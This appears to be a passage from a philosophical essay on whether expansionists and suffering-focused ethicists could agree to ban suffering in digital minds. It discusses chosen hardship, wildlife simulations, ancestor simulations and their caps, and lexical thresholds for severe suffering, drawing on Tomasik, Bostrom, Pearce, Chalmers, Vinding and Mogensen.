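Pain doesn't have to last, however. A bad hip keeps hurting long after its owner has seen a doctor, when the pain no longer does her any good. A designer could make the pain stop as soon as the person had understood it. She could also make it weaker, because a digital person can restore a damaged finger from a backup and so has less to fear from an injury. One scientific paper, quoted in the comments, goes further and describes a hypothetical nervous system without internal conflict, in which running across hot sand to reach water would feel good because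 it was the right thing to do. With such a nervous system, the man in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example could enjoy crossing the sand as well as swimming.

Better signals could probably replace agony, even if they left some moments of discomfort. They would satisfy someone who values pain for what it prevents, but not someone who wants the hardship itself.

### Suffering that people choose

People pay large sums to climb Everest, where they are cold, exhausted and short of breath. In a passage reproduced in *Real Solutions, Virtually*, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argues that anyone who learns a really new skill must partly welcome awkwardness and mistakes. He says some parts of the mind find mountain climbing horrible while others enjoy forcing them to do it.

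A complete ban would stop a digital mountaineer from feeling the cold. Engineers could offer her a difficult but comfortable climb, but she might say it was no longer the same climb. She would then lose something under the ban, and the only people to gain would be those who object to her suffering more than she does. Many suffering-focused pluralists respect autonomy and might be willing to exempt her. A strong negative utilitarian wouldn't, since her suffering counts for him whether or not she agreed to it. But he would be using up bargaining power to prevent a tiny part of the suffering he fears.

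An exemption from the ban would have to let the mountaineer stop, which is a problem for people who want the danger to feel real. In Nozick's machine, you forget that you entered, so the experiences convince you. Suppose the mountaineer asks for the same treatment because she won't be properly frightened if she remembers that she is safe. Once on the mountain, she can't withdraw her consent because she doesn't know she gave it. Someone outside could watch her and end the climb if her suffering passed a limit she had set beforehand. But she would still have chosen to be deceived about her situation in order to feel that something was at stake, putting that feeling ahead of any demand for contact with reality.

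Consent is much less persuasive when it comes from a mind created to give it. A film studio that wants an actor who will really freeze to death might design a digital man who longs to do so. He would sincerely agree when the director asked him. But the studio would have chosen his answer before he existed, and it couldn't have had his permission to create him.

Parents shape their children's wishes too, and we still let a climber's daughter climb. But parents rarely want a child so that she can suffer, and a child usually grows up with other interests and may take up the piano instead. This suggests that the digital man's agreement counts for more if the studio would have given him this wish even with no use for his suffering, and if he could have changed his mind and still had a decent life. If the studio would have deleted him for refusing, his agreement counts for very little. Bostrom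 and Shulman think we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even willing ones, which rules out the film.

Copying creates another loophole. If the mountaineer agrees to one painful climb and then makes a million copies of herself, each copy will remember agreeing. It seems reasonable for her to accept hardship for herself, but each copy has to live through its own climb and should have its own right to stop.

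Her consent also doesn't cover anyone else on the mountain. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (2014), Tomasik suggests that the makers of virtual worlds may give background animals lifelike brains for realism, and that the monsters in future games may be as sentient as wild animals are now. A player who wants real stakes needs a monster that can beat her, but it doesn't have to suffer when she wins. She also isn't deceived, because she can know that it doesn't suffer.

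The need for real stakes therefore makes a ban a substantial concession only if the ban covers mild and chosen suffering. Expansionists and suffering reducers would both lose little by agreeing to a ban that exempted hardship people chose and could end, provided that the exemption excluded minds made to order.

### Nature with the predation left in

Someone who wants authentic nature can't offer to keep only the mild suffering, because predators have to kill to eat. Ned Hettinger, an environmental philosopher whom Tomasik quotes, thinks that respecting nature includes respecting "painful killings for the purpose of life support".

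Tomasik proposes a compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists in which robots and painless simulations replace some of the animals. If total victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat 0, a fight that either side is equally likely to win is worth 50 to each. The compromise is worth about 60, but only to ecologists who will accept the replacements, so it depends on how many ecologists disagree with Hettinger.

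Tomasik illustrates the available deals with a formula in which the ecologists get 100 − *x*²/100 when the welfarists get a value of *x*. At *x* = 60, the ecologists get 64. Under this formula, losing the first animals hardly matters to the ecologists, who still have 99 when *x* is 10. If they instead cared equally about every wild animal and wouldn't accept substitutes, they would get 100 − *x*, or 40 when the welfarists got 60. Other ecologists might care mostly about wholeness, so that half an ecosystem was worth only a quarter as much to them as a complete one. They would value the remaining 40% at 16.

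| What the ecologists want | Value to them of a deal worth 60 to the welfarists | Would they rather fight, for an expected 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Variety and large animals, with some substitutes | 64 | No |
| Every wild animal equally, with no substitutes | 40 | Yes |
| Ecosystems as complete as possible | 16 | Yes |

In the second case, the two values always add up to 100, so no split is better for both sides than an even gamble. In the third, splitting the ecosystems evenly gives the ecologists only 25, so they would much prefer the gamble. Tomasik thinks that people whose values rise this steeply are rare.

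If the ecologists do accept substitutes, the welfarists can gain a lot even from a weak position. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight. He applies a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The welfarists get 34 from the deal, compared with an expected 20 from fighting, and the ecologists get 88, compared with 80. This is encouraging for suffering reducers, who are probably the weaker party in the bargain over space.

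The substitutes may still suffer. Tomasik thinks robot animals would probably suffer to some degree to get around in the world. They would have no predators to fear, and if they didn't compete for resources, they could manage with simpler minds. But because they would run on computers, a ban on every suffering computation would forbid a slightly uncomfortable robot zebra while allowing a lion to eat a real one, which is the opposite of what the welfarists want.

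The painless simulations have a similar problem. When a predator ate a virtual zebra, the engineers could stop modelling the zebra's experience and animate only its body, and a person on a virtual safari would see no difference. But hunger, cold and fear direct a wild animal's behaviour throughout its life, so skipping its last few minutes would leave most of its suffering in place. To remove the rest, the engineers would have to replace those feelings with painless signals that produced the same behaviour. That would suit people who want to watch wildlife or study how a herd moves, but not Hettinger or anyone else who values how nature works as well as how it looks.

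Ecologists this strict may not care about a ban on suffering computations, because they want living animals. The chemist Michael Mautner proposes an ethics whose goal is to spread life through the galaxy, and he measures success in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it survives. Simulated animals add nothing to this measure, so Mautner could accept the ban without giving up anything he wants and still seed planets with life. Suffering reducers who worry about wildlife would gain nothing from his agreement. They would have to ask him separately to leave the planets alone, or to send only microbes and plants.

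That leaves people who would accept a simulated forest but insist that its animals suffer. This combination is unusual but coherent. Tomasik imagines environmentalists who simulate nature on a huge scale for its own sake, perhaps with no human observers. If they value the struggle for survival itself, whether or not it is simulated, no painless substitute will satisfy them. The suffering wouldn't be mild, since most wild animals die soon after birth. Agreeing to a ban would be a large sacrifice for these environmentalists, and they might want a lot in return. An expansionist who only wants people's lives to be truthful or challenging would not have to make that sacrifice.

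## Simulations of history and of past people

Many more people would like to see the past than would insist on making simulated animals suffer, and an accurate simulation of the past would include its plagues, wars and everyday pain. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) uses the term "ancestor-simulation" for a model of the entire mental history of humankind, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. The term also fits smaller projects, such as a simulation of one medieval town with conscious inhabitants. A complete ban on suffering computations would forbid nearly all ancestor-simulations, because almost everyone suffers at some point in their life.

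### Why a humane person might run one

In *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?*, a message to an academic mailing list, Jenkins (2006) names several uses for completely realistic simulations, including historical research, "reflective nostalgia", and backing up civilisation in dangerous times. A historian could watch the Black Death reach a village that left no records, then run the year again with one ship delayed. Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, mentions that some fellow transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits, might run a simulation to see where different choices in their own lives would have led.

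Other people want to bring back the dead. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin proposes that a future AI gather every trace of the past, including letters, videos and DNA from graves and old furniture, and run a simulation of human history that matches them. Whenever someone died in the simulation, the AI would record her mind and move it to a second simulation, which would at first look like the afterlife her religion had promised. The AI would gradually teach her about the real world. Turchin wants to simulate everybody at once because simulating one person means simulating parts of the lives of the hundreds or thousands of people she dealt with. He estimates that even a version with biological bodies would need no more than one solar system.

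The plan assumes that a copy is the same person as the original if she can't tell from the inside which of them she is. Anyone who rejects this will think that Turchin's plan would only produce lookalikes. He also has to explain why we shouldn't use the resources to create new, happy people instead. He replies that we care for the terminally ill, although paying surrogate mothers to bear healthy children would be much cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because the dead, unlike the terminally ill, don't suffer if we neglect them. But someone who misses her mother won't accept a happy stranger as a replacement. Turchin adds that the mother would miss her own parents, and they would miss theirs, so the obligation to bring back the dead eventually extends to everyone who ever lived.

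The Effective Altruism Forum essay *very accurate ancestor simulation* defends resurrection on utilitarian grounds. It argues that the suffering is necessary, and small compared with the well-being of countless people over a possibly infinite future. In the terms used earlier, this is compensated suffering, and if the benefit were infinite, no finite exchange rate could make the suffering outweigh it. However, new people could enjoy an equally long future without anyone reliving the Black Death. So only the additional value of giving that future to the dead, rather than to new people, counts against the suffering. That value may be zero for a classical utilitarian but enormous for someone who thinks we owe the dead such a future.

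Finally, a person might run a simulation because she thinks a world like ours is worth having. Most people are glad to be alive despite their troubles, and she might want to give more people the chance to live.

### Would an advanced civilisation forbid them?

Bostrom considers a ban in his argument that we may be living in a simulation. A technologically mature civilisation could run so many ancestor simulations that simulated people would vastly outnumber the originals. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage fail to reach maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs many ancestor simulations, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

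He suggests that mature civilisations might choose not to run such simulations because they come to recognise that the suffering of the people inside makes it wrong. But it isn't clear to him that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think it very valuable that ours exists. He also notes that moral agreement would not be enough without a society that could stop people who wanted to run simulations anyway. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers likewise lists several possibilities that might keep the number of simulated people low, including that simulators will avoid creating conscious people, and argues that we can't know that any of them holds.

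Bostrom's doubt is a weaker objection to a ban than it first seems. Someone who is glad that humanity exists prefers our history to an empty planet, but a simulator could also choose a history without the Black Death. One can consistently think that humanity was worth creating despite all its suffering and that it would be wrong to repeat that suffering when we could avoid it.

David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through technology, finds it inconceivable that a civilisation which had done so would re-create our era. On his website HedWeb, he argues that "running an ancestor-simulation" sounds reasonable only until we describe it as re-creating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. He says we would lock up anyone who planned these things today, whatever they called the project. Pearce also expects greater intelligence to bring greater empathy, so that our descendants would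 understand such suffering too well to re-create it. He answers the objection that most people think life is worth its pains by saying that the same computers could run paradises instead. He adds that our satisfaction with the world is partly status quo bias, since we care for sick children but don't set out to create more of them.

Redescription is persuasive, but it can make ordinary decisions look terrible too. Parents create someone who will almost certainly grieve, fall ill and die, and we don't usually blame them, because they also create everything else in their child's life. A simulator could defend recreating history in the same way. But parents don't know what will happen to their child and can hope for the best, while a simulator who copies a known history knows which children will starve and has to make sure that they do.

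Lyons thinks that a society committed to Pearce's abolitionism would be morally bound not to simulate our era. This is true almost by definition, but it matters only if expansionists adopt that philosophy. If they all did, they would give up nothing by accepting a ban on ancestor simulations. But Pearce is a negative utilitarian, as Raal notes in introducing an interview with him, so the fact that he finds such simulations inconceivable is a poor guide to what expansionists would do. Turchin and *very accurate ancestor simulation* already describe such simulations, both with humane aims. Pearce admits that his prediction of universal benevolence is speculative.

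### When is it permissible to create simulated lives?

Chalmers, in *Reality+* (2022), asks when we may create a simulation and when we may end one. He says that cosmologists don't need an ethics board to simulate galaxies, because nobody lives in the simulations. But an intelligence agency would be doing something horrific if it simulated human beings in full detail to study their reactions to torture, and the simulated people were conscious. Chalmers thinks a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious in the same way as the brain. He also thinks consciousness is what makes someone matter morally, so simulated people would matter as much as we do, and it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one ordinary human. He asks anyone who disagrees to suppose that we are simulated, and to consider whether our simulators may kill five of us to save one of their own.

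Equal moral status doesn't settle whether we may create simulated people who will suffer, since we create ordinary people who will suffer whenever we have children. But it suggests testing a simulation by imagining the same project with ordinary people. If a historian proposed to fill an empty planet with people who believed they were living in fourteenth-century Europe, and then release the plague, no ethics board would approve, however much he might learn. Simulating the plague with conscious people would be wrong for the same reason.

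Resurrection does better on this test. The people who suffer in Turchin's simulation also receive the afterlife, so running it is like performing a painful operation on a patient who can't be asked. A surgeon should still respect a patient's written refusal. Turchin suggests replacing people who object with "non-player characters", as in a video game. But he also thinks we should perhaps not take a refusal literally, in which case it would protect people very little. His reason is that someone who refuses out of fear of an evil AI makes it more likely that such an AI will be the one to revive her.

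*Very accurate ancestor simulation* offers a different defence, that the suffering may be moot because it has already happened once. This can't be right if Chalmers is right about moral status. A woman who has a second migraine suffers again, even if it is exactly like the first.

### Would an edited history do?

These people would give up much less under a ban if they could simulate history without the suffering and still get what they want from it. Pearce suggests simulating how our ancestors behaved without simulating their experience, much as we simulate the weather. If Chalmers is right, engineers couldn't do this by copying brains exactly, because the copies would be conscious. They would need some other way to produce the same behaviour, and Bostrom doubts that anything could behave just like a person without having experiences. Pearce, however, suspects that ordinary computers can't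 be conscious at all. In that case, every history simulated on them is already painless, and a ban wouldn't rule out any of them.

Engineers could also keep people conscious but skip their worst moments. Bostrom points out that simulators could cut out parts of a person's life and give her false memories of them. He derives a "farfetched" solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and we only remember suffering, though he admits that nobody can take this seriously while in pain. Turchin would use the technique to skip unbearable suffering and estimate its effects on the sufferer. But he would skip only suffering more extreme than most people ever experience, such as burning to death. He could accept a ban on such agony and keep almost everything he wants. The ban might also satisfy a suffering reducer who cares only about the most extreme agony, but it would leave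 famine, bereavement and most illness in the simulations.

Turchin sees a difficulty with going further, because an AI that could predict what people would do after suffering without simulating the suffering wouldn't need to simulate history. This is too pessimistic about some cases. For example, the AI doesn't need to simulate a man's last minutes in a fire to know that he dies. The difficulty is more plausible in his other example, where someone must decide whether to pay for an implant after a night of toothache. The AI could skip the night and pick the decision at random, but the simulated person might then do something that the real one didn't.

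How much such errors matter depends on the purpose. A historian who wants to know how wool reached Florence doesn't need the simulated people to have toothaches. One who asks why a hungry town revolted in March rather than May needs to know how hunger affected people's patience, and a random guess would make the answer unreliable. Some historians may also want to know what it felt like to live through a famine, and they can't learn that from a simulation in which nobody is hungry. A ban on suffering would therefore rule out some historical questions but leave many others open.

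Nostalgia requires much less. A visitor who wants to spend an afternoon in her grandparents' city needs the trams, the songs and people to talk to, and contented digital actors could play the people. If she wants everything to be authentic, she may be disappointed, but even a conscious copy would not be the city her grandparents knew. Backing up civilisation requires even less, since a backup is useful in storage and nobody has to run it until there is a disaster.

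The transhumanists who want to explore other choices they could have made are harder to satisfy. Someone who wonders what would have happened if she had left her husband presumably wants to know how he would have taken it. If the program can't work that out without simulating his grief, she can get an accurate answer only by making a simulated version of him suffer.

Editing out the suffering is an improvement for someone who wants to create a world because worlds like ours are good. She values the friendships, discoveries and music, and she can have more of them if fewer people die of plague. The ban takes away nothing she wants, unless she also thinks that a good life needs hardship.

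Resurrection is the most difficult purpose, because the revived person should remember her life, and many of her memories may be painful. A woman who lived through a war would be a different person without it. The AI could in principle give her the memories without making her live through the war again, but it would have to know what they should be. Turchin therefore describes a trade-off between suffering and fidelity, and thinks that an exact copy of a person would have to go through all the suffering of that person's life. He hopes that random choices can help. If the universe constantly branches, as in one interpretation of quantum mechanics, then each possible choice after the toothache will occur in some branch, and in at least one of them the AI will revive the right person. In other branches it will revive somebody else, and a daughter there who wanted her mother back would find little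 comfort in its success elsewhere.

*Very accurate ancestor simulation* suggests running the simulation backwards from the present, so that the AI first recovers a person's mind at the end of her life, when her suffering is already over from her point of view. But if the AI then calculates earlier states of her brain in enough detail to make them conscious, she may still suffer, in reverse order. If the AI can stop after recovering her last state, the ban would not prevent her resurrection.

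Removing too much feeling from simulated people could create a new problem. Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", named after the *Star Trek* species, who are conscious but feel no pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. A historian who populated his simulation with Vulcans and switched it off when he finished would obey a ban on suffering, but on Chalmers's view he would be killing billions of people.

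### One run or a million

The number of ancestor simulations may matter far more to a suffering reducer than whether they are allowed at all. Bostrom supposes that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, and that simulating a brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He puts the total for human history at roughly 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, though his figures multiply out to about ten times that. He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the top of the corrected range, about 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, this computer could simulate all of human history in about 15 microseconds, or a million times in 15 seconds.

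Each run would contain 5 trillion years of human life. If 1% of that time were severe suffering, which is only a guess, one run would add 50 billion years of it and a million runs would add 50 quadrillion.

A classical utilitarian has no reason to start a single run if the same 15 microseconds could produce 5 trillion years of happiness, so a ban or a limit would not be a concession for her. Someone who values history has a reason to start one, but perhaps not much reason to start the millionth. He can learn most of what he wants to know from the first run and share the recording with other historians. A few more would help him tell which events were likely and which were luck, but he would learn very little from each run after that.

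Suppose people who value history would give up 60 stars to keep the first run, 9 more to keep the next 99, and only 1 more to keep the remaining 999,900. Suffering reducers would give up a thousandth of a star to prevent each run, or 1,000 stars to prevent all million. The table compares three agreements with what would happen if nothing stopped the million runs.

| Agreement | Runs left | Loss to people who value history (stars) | Gain to suffering reducers (stars) |
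|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 | 100 | 1 | 999.9 |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | 10 | 999.999 |
| Complete ban | 0 | 70 | 1,000 |

A cap of 100 runs gives suffering reducers 99.99% of what a ban would give them, and the other side needs only a little over one star in return. For a ban, it would want more than 70 stars. Suffering reducers could give up that many, but that is about 69 more than under the cap, and preventing the last 100 runs is worth only a tenth of a star to them. They would do better to accept the cap and use the 69 stars to prevent suffering elsewhere.

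The best cap would generally allow another run as long as it is worth more to the people who want it than suffering reducers would give up to prevent it. If suffering reducers would give up 100 stars to prevent even the first run, the ban is the better agreement. They might well give up that much, because one accurate run would repeat all the suffering in human history. A pluralist who thinks that nobody may impose unbearable suffering for others' benefit would also reject any cap above zero, unless the permitted runs left out such suffering.

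A cap is a concession only if someone would otherwise exceed it. Most historians might stop after a few runs anyway. But Bostrom counts a civilisation as interested in ancestor simulations if even some individuals in it want to run them and have the resources. If one computer can do a million runs in 15 seconds, a single enthusiast could create far more suffering than all the historians who stop after a few. Suffering reducers should therefore care most about whether the cap stops such enthusiasts, even if nearly everyone else who signs it gives up nothing.

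Some people who want to resurrect the dead would refuse a low cap. Turchin's basic plan needs only one history in each branch of the universe, with random choices filling the gaps. But he also worries that a hostile AI might revive people to torture them. He proposes that benevolent AIs run so many copies of each person that she will almost certainly find herself in one of theirs. Each side would then have a reason to keep adding copies as long as it feared the other was doing the same. A cap would remove the reason for this race if it bound everyone, but it would defeat Turchin's purpose if it bound only the benevolent AIs.

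The agreement would also have to define what counts as a run. Bostrom describes "me-simulations", which contain only one fully simulated person, and calculates that about 100 billion of them would hold as many minds as one ancestor simulation. If the cap counted a simulation of either kind as one run, it would let a historian simulate all of humanity 100 times but stop someone from reliving her own youth a few hundred times. A cap on the total years of simulated life would be fairer. A cap on the years of severe suffering would be better still, because it would encourage people to edit severe suffering out of the histories they simulate.

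Simulated people might also build computers and run ancestor simulations of their own, so one permitted run could contain a million others. The agreement could count these nested simulations towards the cap, or require historians to end each run before its inhabitants learned to build such computers. But ending a run would kill everyone in it, so historians would need to give the inhabitants somewhere else to live, as Turchin intends to do for everyone who dies in his simulations.

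## Mildly negative states

A ban on severe suffering would allow a simulated history with every plague and war edited out, but a ban on all suffering would not, because that history would still contain dull sermons, wet feet and lost arguments. The wider ban would also forbid a great many digital people who love their lives but are occasionally bored.

### Zero and just below it

Hedonic zero is the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad for the person who has it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that anyone who subtracts pains from pleasures must assume such a point. He allowed that we may only pass through it on the way from pleasure to pain, but he thought that healthy people going about their ordinary business often alternate quickly between moderate pleasure and near indifference.

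Mildly negative states include boredom in a queue, frustration with a stubborn knot, and brief disappointment when a cake fails to rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines pain broadly enough to include irritation and discomfort along with anguish and despair. A ban that used this definition would prohibit these mild states as well as the agony of torture.

Effort is harder to classify. A runner near the end of a race may have aching legs but be enjoying herself enormously, so her experience is well above zero overall even though part of it is unpleasant. Her run would violate a ban on unpleasant feelings, but not a ban on moments that are unpleasant overall. Either rule would be difficult to enforce. If people spend much of their time near zero, as Sidgwick thought, an ordinary mind might break the rule several times an hour, and inspectors would have to detect very small differences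 in feeling.

### What a ban down to zero would forbid

Suppose a digital woman has 99 pleasant hours for every boring one, and each pleasant hour contains 1 unit of happiness and each boring hour 1 unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian would be glad if an engineer could remove the boring hours, but would much rather create the woman with them than not create her. The ban applies to any computation that contains suffering, however, so a single boring hour is enough to prohibit her. By accepting the ban, the classical utilitarian would give up 99 units of happiness for each unit of suffering prevented. Even a weak negative utilitarian who thinks 1 unit of suffering outweighs up to 10 units of happiness would think this was not worth it.

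Someone who values knowledge, friendship and achievement has further reasons to accept the boring hour, because people who learn Greek get stuck and people who have friends sometimes miss them. Some expansionists also think that a good life needs hardship, but they can accept a little boredom as compensated suffering without believing that. Hardly anyone would turn down an extra year of good health because it included some time on hold with the bank.

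How much expansionists would lose therefore depends on whether engineers could build the same people without the moments below zero.

### Views on which every moment below zero counts

David Pearce believes that they could. In his manifesto, HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date. He repeats the goal in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview thirty years later, where he says that all that matters ethically is to minimise and eventually abolish experience below hedonic zero. (He has biology in mind, not computers.)

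Pearce calls himself a lexical negative utilitarian, by which he means that happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. Negative utilitarians want to get rid of boredom, disappointment and even a faint regret that life isn't better. He thinks the surest way to do this is to make life so wonderful that nobody has anything to regret.

Pearce would replace pain with gradients of bliss, in which a person's mood still rises and falls with events but never drops below zero, the neutral point. He cites Jo Cameron, one of a few people whose genes seem to keep them unusually happy, as evidence that people could live like this. A few exceptional cases don't show how a whole civilisation of such people would manage, and Pearce wants researchers to look for hidden drawbacks. If the design works, though, an expansionist could accept a ban on all states below zero, even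 mild ones, and still fill the galaxy with people who think, love and argue much as we do.

Strong negative utilitarians also count every moment below zero. Unlike Pearce, they don't use happiness even as a tiebreaker, so they would consider an empty galaxy as good as a blissful one.

### Views that care mostly about severe suffering

Knutsson and Vinding are most concerned with severe suffering, such as that of someone whose whole family has just been murdered. They give it priority partly because the victim herself may find it unbearable, deny that anything could make up for it, or be too distressed to consent to anything. This reason hardly applies to a contented woman waiting in a queue, who would probably say that she is bored and that her life is very good.

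They reject the idea of a neutral level with positive experiences above it. On their account, a life is either flawed or flawless, and a flawless life is as good as a life can be. (Sidgwick attributes a similar doctrine to Epicurus and thinks common experience refutes it.) They suspect that real people rarely or never have flawless lives, so a ban on everything short of that might forbid all of us. But they need not support so strict a ban, because they can regard boredom as a flaw without giving it much priority. Knutsson summarises his own morality as reducing severe suffering and behaving well.

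Other suffering-focused views set a threshold of severity. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) calls one bad thing lexically worse than another if some amount of it is worse than any amount of the other. Many people think that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as a day of the most extreme suffering. Vinding suggests drawing the line at unbearable suffering, which is so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem draws it much lower, between discomfort and genuine pain. A bad toothache is probably bearable but certainly painful, so a ban based on Klocksiem's line would require expansionists to give up more than one based on Vinding's, though boredom falls well below both lines.

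*Against Negative Utilitarianism* objects that a sequence of small steps undermines such lines. In a version that Vinding discusses, someone burns at 500 degrees Celsius for a day. It would seem worse to burn at 490 degrees for ten days, and worse again to burn at 480 degrees for a hundred. After 45 steps, the person spends 10⁴⁵ days at 50 degrees, which is uncomfortably hot. If every step made things worse, enough mild discomfort would be worse than a day of agony.

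Vinding replies that the example treats temperature as a measure of feeling, when a person who spent that long at 50 degrees would suffer far more than discomfort. This is true, but a critic can rebuild the sequence out of separate moments of feeling, each slightly less intense than the one before. A defender of the line must then deny that every step makes things worse. *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes several ways to do so, including accepting a sharp line, as Klocksiem does, and letting lexical worseness come in degrees. Each state might be lexically worse than the next to a degree of only 0.01, which adds up to 1 over a hundred steps. With degrees, a philosopher doesn't have to name the step at which discomfort becomes something worse, but the parties to a ban would still have to name one, much as legislators have to choose a speed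 limit.

### Mogensen's argument

Some people draw a different line, between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) shows that such a line follows from assumptions many people would accept. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, but examines what we would have to give up to avoid it.

His argument concerns whole lives. Let's call a life of unrelenting agony a tortured life, and a life that is almost but not quite worth living a lousy one. There are two main premises:

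1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that aren't worth living, even if these are only lousy.

Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations (possibly as equals), that the rankings are transitive, and that they don't depend on people who are unaffected by the choice. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

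If ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy ones, then even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 lousy ones. We could then replace the ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with 1,000 lousy ones, without ever making things better. The ten billion tortured lives would therefore be no worse than ten trillion lousy ones, which contradicts the premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 1,000.

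Suppose we add a galaxy full of wonderful lives. By the second premise, if we also add enough lousy lives, perhaps a quadrillion, the whole addition makes things worse. One tortured life is worse than a quadrillion lousy ones, so adding the galaxy with one tortured life instead must be worse still. The same argument works for any number of galaxies, so no amount of happiness can compensate for one tortured life.

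Mogensen shows that even if we give up the assumption that any two populations can be ranked, a weaker conclusion would still follow, that no amount of happiness can compensate for some larger number of tortured lives, such as ten billion. Ten billion is small compared with one estimate he cites, of 10²⁸ future people on average.

A classical utilitarian would reject the first premise and say that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones, because small amounts of badness add up. Many people find this very hard to believe. Someone else might reject the second premise and say that some lives are so good that they justify any number of lousy ones. For example, one could score each life with two numbers, the first for deep matters such as autonomy and the second for trivial pleasures and pains, and use the second only to break ties. If lousy lives are bad only in trivial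 ways, no number of them could outweigh a life with real autonomy.

Mogensen thinks the worst implication of the conclusion is that human extinction seems desirable, because some future person will almost certainly have a tortured life. Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*. He points out that the conclusion compares tortured lives only with good lives. Someone can accept it and still think that killing everyone would be worse than letting the torture continue, because murder and frustrated wishes are bad too. They may also expect humanity to abolish suffering before long. Vinding also isn't sure that extinction would be bad if it happened because people chose to have no more children.

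Vinding also thinks it is unfair of Mogensen to test the view on the child in Omelas, whose misery is horrific but far from the worst possible. This defence is reasonable, but it affects the bargain, because the more extreme the suffering a view treats as beyond compensation, the less of an expansionist's future it rules out. Vinding's reply also won't persuade a classical utilitarian, since it defends the conclusion without giving her a new reason to accept the first premise.

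The argument gives no reason to forbid a boring hour in a good life. A woman who is bored 1% of the time doesn't have a lousy life, let alone a tortured one. But someone might create a program to do one tedious job and then delete it. If that program is conscious and slightly bored throughout, its life has negative welfare overall, and by the second premise enough of these lives could outweigh a galaxy of happy ones. An expansionist who accepts that premise should care whether boredom is a small part of a good life or fills a whole life.

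### A trillion minds that are sometimes bored

Suppose one set of computers runs a trillion minds that spend 1% of their time bored, which is slightly worse than neutral, and the rest mildly happy. At any given time, 10 billion of them are bored and 990 billion are happy. Another set runs a million minds in constant agony. Suppose also that a pleasant hour is worth 1 unit to the mind that has it, a boring hour −1 and an hour of agony −1,000.

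| View | The trillion minds, per hour | The million minds, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | +980 billion | −1 billion |
| Tenfold exchange rate | +890 billion | −10 billion |
| Threshold between boredom and agony | Good overall, if happiness can outweigh boredom | Worse than any amount of boredom |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | −10 billion | −1 billion |

Everyone except the strong negative utilitarian is glad that the trillion minds exist. With these intensities, a weak negative utilitarian would need an exchange rate above 99 to wish that they didn't.

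The views divide differently if we can end either the boredom or the agony, but not both, and everything else stays the same. Ending the boredom removes 10 billion units of suffering an hour, and ending the agony removes 1 billion. Someone who just adds up suffering and happiness would end the boredom and leave a million minds in agony. So would someone with a tenfold exchange rate, because she multiplies both figures by ten. A high exchange rate makes her less willing to accept suffering in exchange for happiness, but it doesn't make her put severe suffering first. On the threshold view, severe suffering does come first, so we should end the agony.

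A critic could say that the threshold verdict comes from scope neglect, our tendency to ignore how many individuals a problem affects, since nobody can picture 10 billion bored minds. *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (Vinding, 2022) contrasts this with intensity neglect. Most of us can't picture agony very well either, so our first reaction to the example could be wrong in either direction.

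The result also depends heavily on the figure of −1,000. At −10,000 the boredom and the agony would be equally bad in total, and at −1,000,000 the agony would be a hundred times worse. Tomasik, who doubts that even billions of years of happiness could outweigh a minute of burning alive, would use a far larger number. He could then agree with the threshold view about this example without believing in a threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a general version of this position, on which the worst suffering is so bad that no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse. This is a strong claim if the future is large. If 10²⁵ minds lived around one star and were bored 1% of the time, the agony of a million minds would be worse than all that boredom only if agony were more than 10¹⁷ times as intense.

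### Which part of the ban to ask for

A suffering reducer who believes in a threshold between boredom and agony has good reason to leave boredom out of the ban. Suppose she would give 500 stars to end agony and 1 more to end every other state below zero, while expansionists would want 2 stars in return for giving up agony and another 300 for giving up the rest. A ban on agony alone leaves her 498 stars better off. A complete ban leaves her only 199 better off, because she gives 300 more stars for something she values at 1.

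Expansionists may have no use for agony, so agreeing to ban it may not be a concession, even though that ban is what a negotiator who wants to prevent suffering cares about most. Banning boredom would be a concession, but she doesn't much want it. She might be tempted to demand it anyway, then drop the demand in exchange for stricter inspections. This would be the same trick as an expansionist pretending to want suffering computations, and it would make her other claims harder to believe.

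Her one legitimate reason to care about milder states is that they might get worse. If one in a million of the trillion minds slipped from boredom into lasting agony, a million minds would be in agony, as many as in the other set of computers. Vinding points out that even a pain of constant intensity can become unbearable if it lasts long enough. A sensible agreement would therefore set its limit some way above the threshold and require builders to end a painful process before it got close.

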